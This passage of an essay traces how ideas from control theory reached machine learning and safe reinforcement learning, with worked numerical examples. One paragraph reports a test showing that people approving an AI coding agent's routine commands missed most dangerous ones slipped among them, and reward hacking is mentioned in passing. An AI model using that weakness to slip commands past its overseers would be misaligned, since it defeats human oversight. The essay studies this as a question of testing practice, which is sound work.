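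| PID control, 1920s | Stooke and colleagues, 2020 | yes | import | control of a learned multiplier |
| Lyapunov functions, 1892; reachability analysis, 2005 | Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017; Fisac and colleagues, 2019 | yes | import | learning the model or the safety value from data |
| Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors, 1987 | Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | no | common descent | a learning agent inside the loop |
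| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978; Bainbridge, 1983 | Feng and colleagues, 2025 | no | rediscovery or indirect import | levels defined by the user's role |
| Closed-loop identification, 1970s | Perdomo and colleagues, 2020; Krueger and colleagues, 2020 | no | partial rediscovery | hidden incentives to change the data |

In half of the rows, the paper imported the idea and cited its source, which is more than one would expect from the complaint. But these papers are influential, so they cannot show how thousands of ordinary ones treat control theory.

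Some of the entries are open to dispute. For example, the shielding paper does not cite Ramadge and Wonham, but Ehlers, who co-wrote it, knew their theory. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote papers that cite the control literature on constraints and PID, but he also co-wrote the 2012 paper whose review of earlier work omits dual control. A researcher can evidently know one part of control theory well and overlook another.

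The entry for dual control also depends on how one tells the history. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) describes how approximations to dual control eventually became modern reinforcement learning. If so, the field inherited safe exploration and then forgot it. Vernade and colleagues instead begin with an algorithm for training neural networks, which researchers soon connected to adaptive control. On their account, the field inherited less that it could forget.

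### Contact between the fields

Matni and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there had been "relatively little contact" between the two communities until recently. The Learning for Dynamics and Control conference began that year, and Recht, Tomlin and Zeilinger helped edit the proceedings of its second and third meetings. In December 2020 Shamma gave an invited lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He pointed out in his abstract that feedback control had achieved "super-human performance" for decades. On the control side, the conference sessions that Schoellig and colleagues review have drawn papers from more than 100 institutions since 2016.

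Publication counts are less informative about how ideas travelled between fields. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, estimate that the literature on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years. They do not break the total down by research community, and a field can grow this fast without its researchers reading work from neighbouring fields.

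The review by Brunke and colleagues is more useful for showing where researchers use control methods. It sorts methods into three groups: those that guarantee a robot will respect its constraints, those that keep it within them with a stated probability, and those that only encourage it to comply. Reinforcement learning without a prior model of the robot generally falls into the last group. Methods with stronger assurances mostly start with a model and use tools such as robust control or barrier functions. The gap remained in 2026, when Schoellig and colleagues published a table of the guarantees each family of methods offers and entered "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning.

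Robotics researchers mostly import ideas from control theory because control engineers were already studying robots. The same people also work in both fields. Schoellig, for example, co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning with Lyapunov functions, the 2021 review and the 2026 tutorial.

Writers on language models and long-term risk have used control theory less. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, acknowledges that accidents like those it discusses arise "in almost any engineering discipline", and says that problems such as side effects and reward hacking had received "so little study in the past". Wiener had described both problems, but in essays that offered no method for preventing them, so the remark about little study is fair as a description of technical work.

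Perrier writes that formal optimal control is "often implicit or absent" in alignment research. He supports this judgement with examples rather than a count of citations. The judgement is also becoming less accurate, because several of the researchers who now apply reachability analysis to language models, including Bajcsy, Fisac and Bansal, previously used it on robots.

### Losses that can be shown

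A missing citation does no harm by itself, so critics can show harm only with cases in which researchers repeated an error someone had already diagnosed, proved a known result again, or skipped a test that older practice would have required.

The clearest repeated error is the oscillating Lagrange multiplier. Platt and Barr analysed it in 1988, but Achiam and colleagues still ran into it in 2017, and a simple remedy came only in 2020. In the meantime, simulated robots broke their limits more often than they needed to. The case complicates the critics' argument because Platt and Barr had presented their analysis at a neural networks conference, so learning researchers had lost track of their own literature as well as the control engineers'.

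Safe exploration is a milder example. Control theorists stressed in the 1960s and 1970s that a controller should account for uncertainty in its estimates. The method that Hans and colleagues published in 2008 did not do this, though their agent came to no harm.

Duplicate proofs have done little harm. For example, Perdomo and colleagues used a fixed-point argument much like one that economists used in 1954, but they used it as part of new work on retraining.

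Another possible duplicate concerns a learner's regret. In the 1980s Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins studied a controller designed only to keep the variance of the state low. They showed that its regret over T steps must grow at least as fast as log T, and Lai then showed that a controller can achieve this rate. Anders Rantzer later proved that a simple adaptive controller also achieves it for a plant with one state variable. His bound applies to the expected regret after a start-up period, so it is useful with finite data, unlike a result that holds only in the limit of infinite data. Rantzer is a control theorist, so even if the proofs were identical, this would be a poor example of learning researchers ignoring control.

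The most serious loss was that researchers skipped tests. In 2000, Morimoto and Doya checked their learned policy against the known H-infinity solution. Pinto and colleagues later revived the approach on walking robots, which have no known solution to check against. Three more years passed before Zhang, Hu and Başar tested this kind of training on linear plants and found that it could be unstable.

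In 1978 Doyle advised checking the margins of every controller. This also has an obvious equivalent in a simulator: change the plant and see whether the policy still works. But Brunke and colleagues found that the environments used to test reinforcement learning were often deterministic and ignored such variation. A policy could therefore score well and still fail after a modest change in the plant, as the Half-Cheetah policy did.

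Of the skipped tests, the one most directly relevant to deployed systems is whether someone who approves a long series of routine requests will notice a dangerous one. Bainbridge's work gave designers good reason to doubt it. Claude Code nevertheless relied on such approvals by default, and Anthropic did not publish its test of them until 2026. People missed most of the dangerous commands in that test. Anthropic may have run earlier tests that it did not publish, and the result does not measure how much harm got past real users. But the test required only an altered permission request and some testers, and the reasons for running it were decades old.

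Control theorists have also helped find a fault in a widely used training method, though outside safety research. The heavy-ball method adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss and carries over part of each step to the next. Recht told Beyer (2015), in *Machine learning in the wild*, that everybody assumed the method worked, although nobody had proved that it converges. Recht and two control theorists, Laurent Lessard and Andy Packard, analysed it as a dynamical system and found cases where it never converges with off-the-shelf settings.

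A single parameter *x* is enough to show this. Suppose the loss has its minimum at 0 and its slope is

25x for x below 1; x + 24 for x from 1 to 2; 25x − 24 for x above 2

With the standard settings for curvature between 1 and 25 (a step size of 1/9 and a carry-over of 4/9), the method can cycle forever through 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12. Recht and his colleagues also found settings that make it always converge. This example supports the critics well, because people were relying on the method and the tools for analysing such systems were already decades old.

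### Whether the older results applied

Learning researchers can reply that most control theorems did not fit their problems. Brunke and colleagues write that robust control is largely limited to linear systems with bounded errors, and that adaptive control requires designers to know the form of the uncertainty. Neither covers a neural network that steers a drone from camera images. Learning researchers also had reason to expect general methods to win. Vernade and colleagues cite Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods using large amounts of computing eventually outperform those built on human expertise.

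Translating between the fields can also introduce errors. A control engineer calls a process "continuous" if it runs without end, while a reinforcement learning researcher usually means that its states or actions are continuous quantities. Differences in vocabulary like this are easy to resolve, but a theorem's assumptions are harder to translate. Someone who applied the log T result from the 1980s to the linear quadratic regulator would badly underestimate the regret, which Simchowitz and Foster proved must grow like √T in that setting. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

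The difference comes from the penalty on control effort. Without a penalty, the best policy for x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) is u = −1.2x, which cancels the state. A plant with coefficients 2.4 and 2 instead of 1.2 and 1 would behave identically under this policy and has the same best policy, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. With a penalty, plants that behave identically under one policy can have different best policies, and the learner has to accept worse control while it experiments to distinguish them.

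Control engineers' habit of designing for the worst case can also mislead. Recht told Beyer that his group had tried to train models on several processors at once, using locks to coordinate them. Feng Niu, a frustrated graduate student, turned the locks off, and training became much faster. Someone who designed only for the worst case would have kept the locks, because in that case removing them would have degraded performance. But the errors were random and largely harmless. Recht compared them to a sum of 20 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The sum can reach 20, but if coin flips decide the signs, that happens about once in a million tries, and a typical sum is around 5 in size.

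These replies are convincing about theorems, since control engineers often had no theorem about limited data to offer when learning researchers needed one. They are much less convincing about tests. Changing the friction in a simulator, trying an algorithm on a linear plant with a known answer, or slipping a dangerous command into a series of harmless ones required no new mathematics or faster computers.

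### What control engineers took from machine learning

Before the 2000s, control theorists mostly proved that estimates of a plant would become correct as the data grew without limit. An engineer cannot use such a proof to decide when to stop experimenting. In the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) under u(t) = −0.7x(t), the small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the error in the coefficient of x(t) is below 0.5. If a theorem about finite data shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error after T measurements is below 5/√T, the engineer can stop after any number of measurements above 100.

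Matni and colleagues describe how control theorists took this approach from statistical learning. Early bounds on the data required were very conservative and grew exponentially with the complexity of the plant. If each extra state variable doubled the data required, going from 10 variables to 20 would multiply it by about a thousand. Dean, Recht and colleagues later proved a bound for linear plants that grows only in proportion to the number of variables, if the engineer can measure the whole state and run independent trials. Others extended such results to data from a single run and to unstable plants. Robust control had always required a set of possible plants, and engineers could now calculate one from data with a stated confidence.

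Control engineers also adopted neural networks as certificates. Many traditional Lyapunov functions are quadratic, so the regions they certify are ellipses, which may poorly fit the true region of attraction, the set of states from which the plant recovers. In 2018 Spencer Richards and colleagues used a neural network whose structure preserves the properties a Lyapunov function needs. Brunke and colleagues report that the function's more flexible shape gives a less conservative estimate of this region.

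The small-gain theorem, in turn, can certify a neural network that acts as part of a controller. Suppose a network N adds its output to the earlier loop:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + N(x(t))

The original loop has a gain of 2, so it remains stable with the network added if the network's output changes by less than 0.5 for each unit change in its input. Engineers can enforce this limit during training. But Brunke and colleagues report that such stability guarantees often depend on a particular structure in the controlled system's dynamics, and that researchers have not yet extended them to robots in general.
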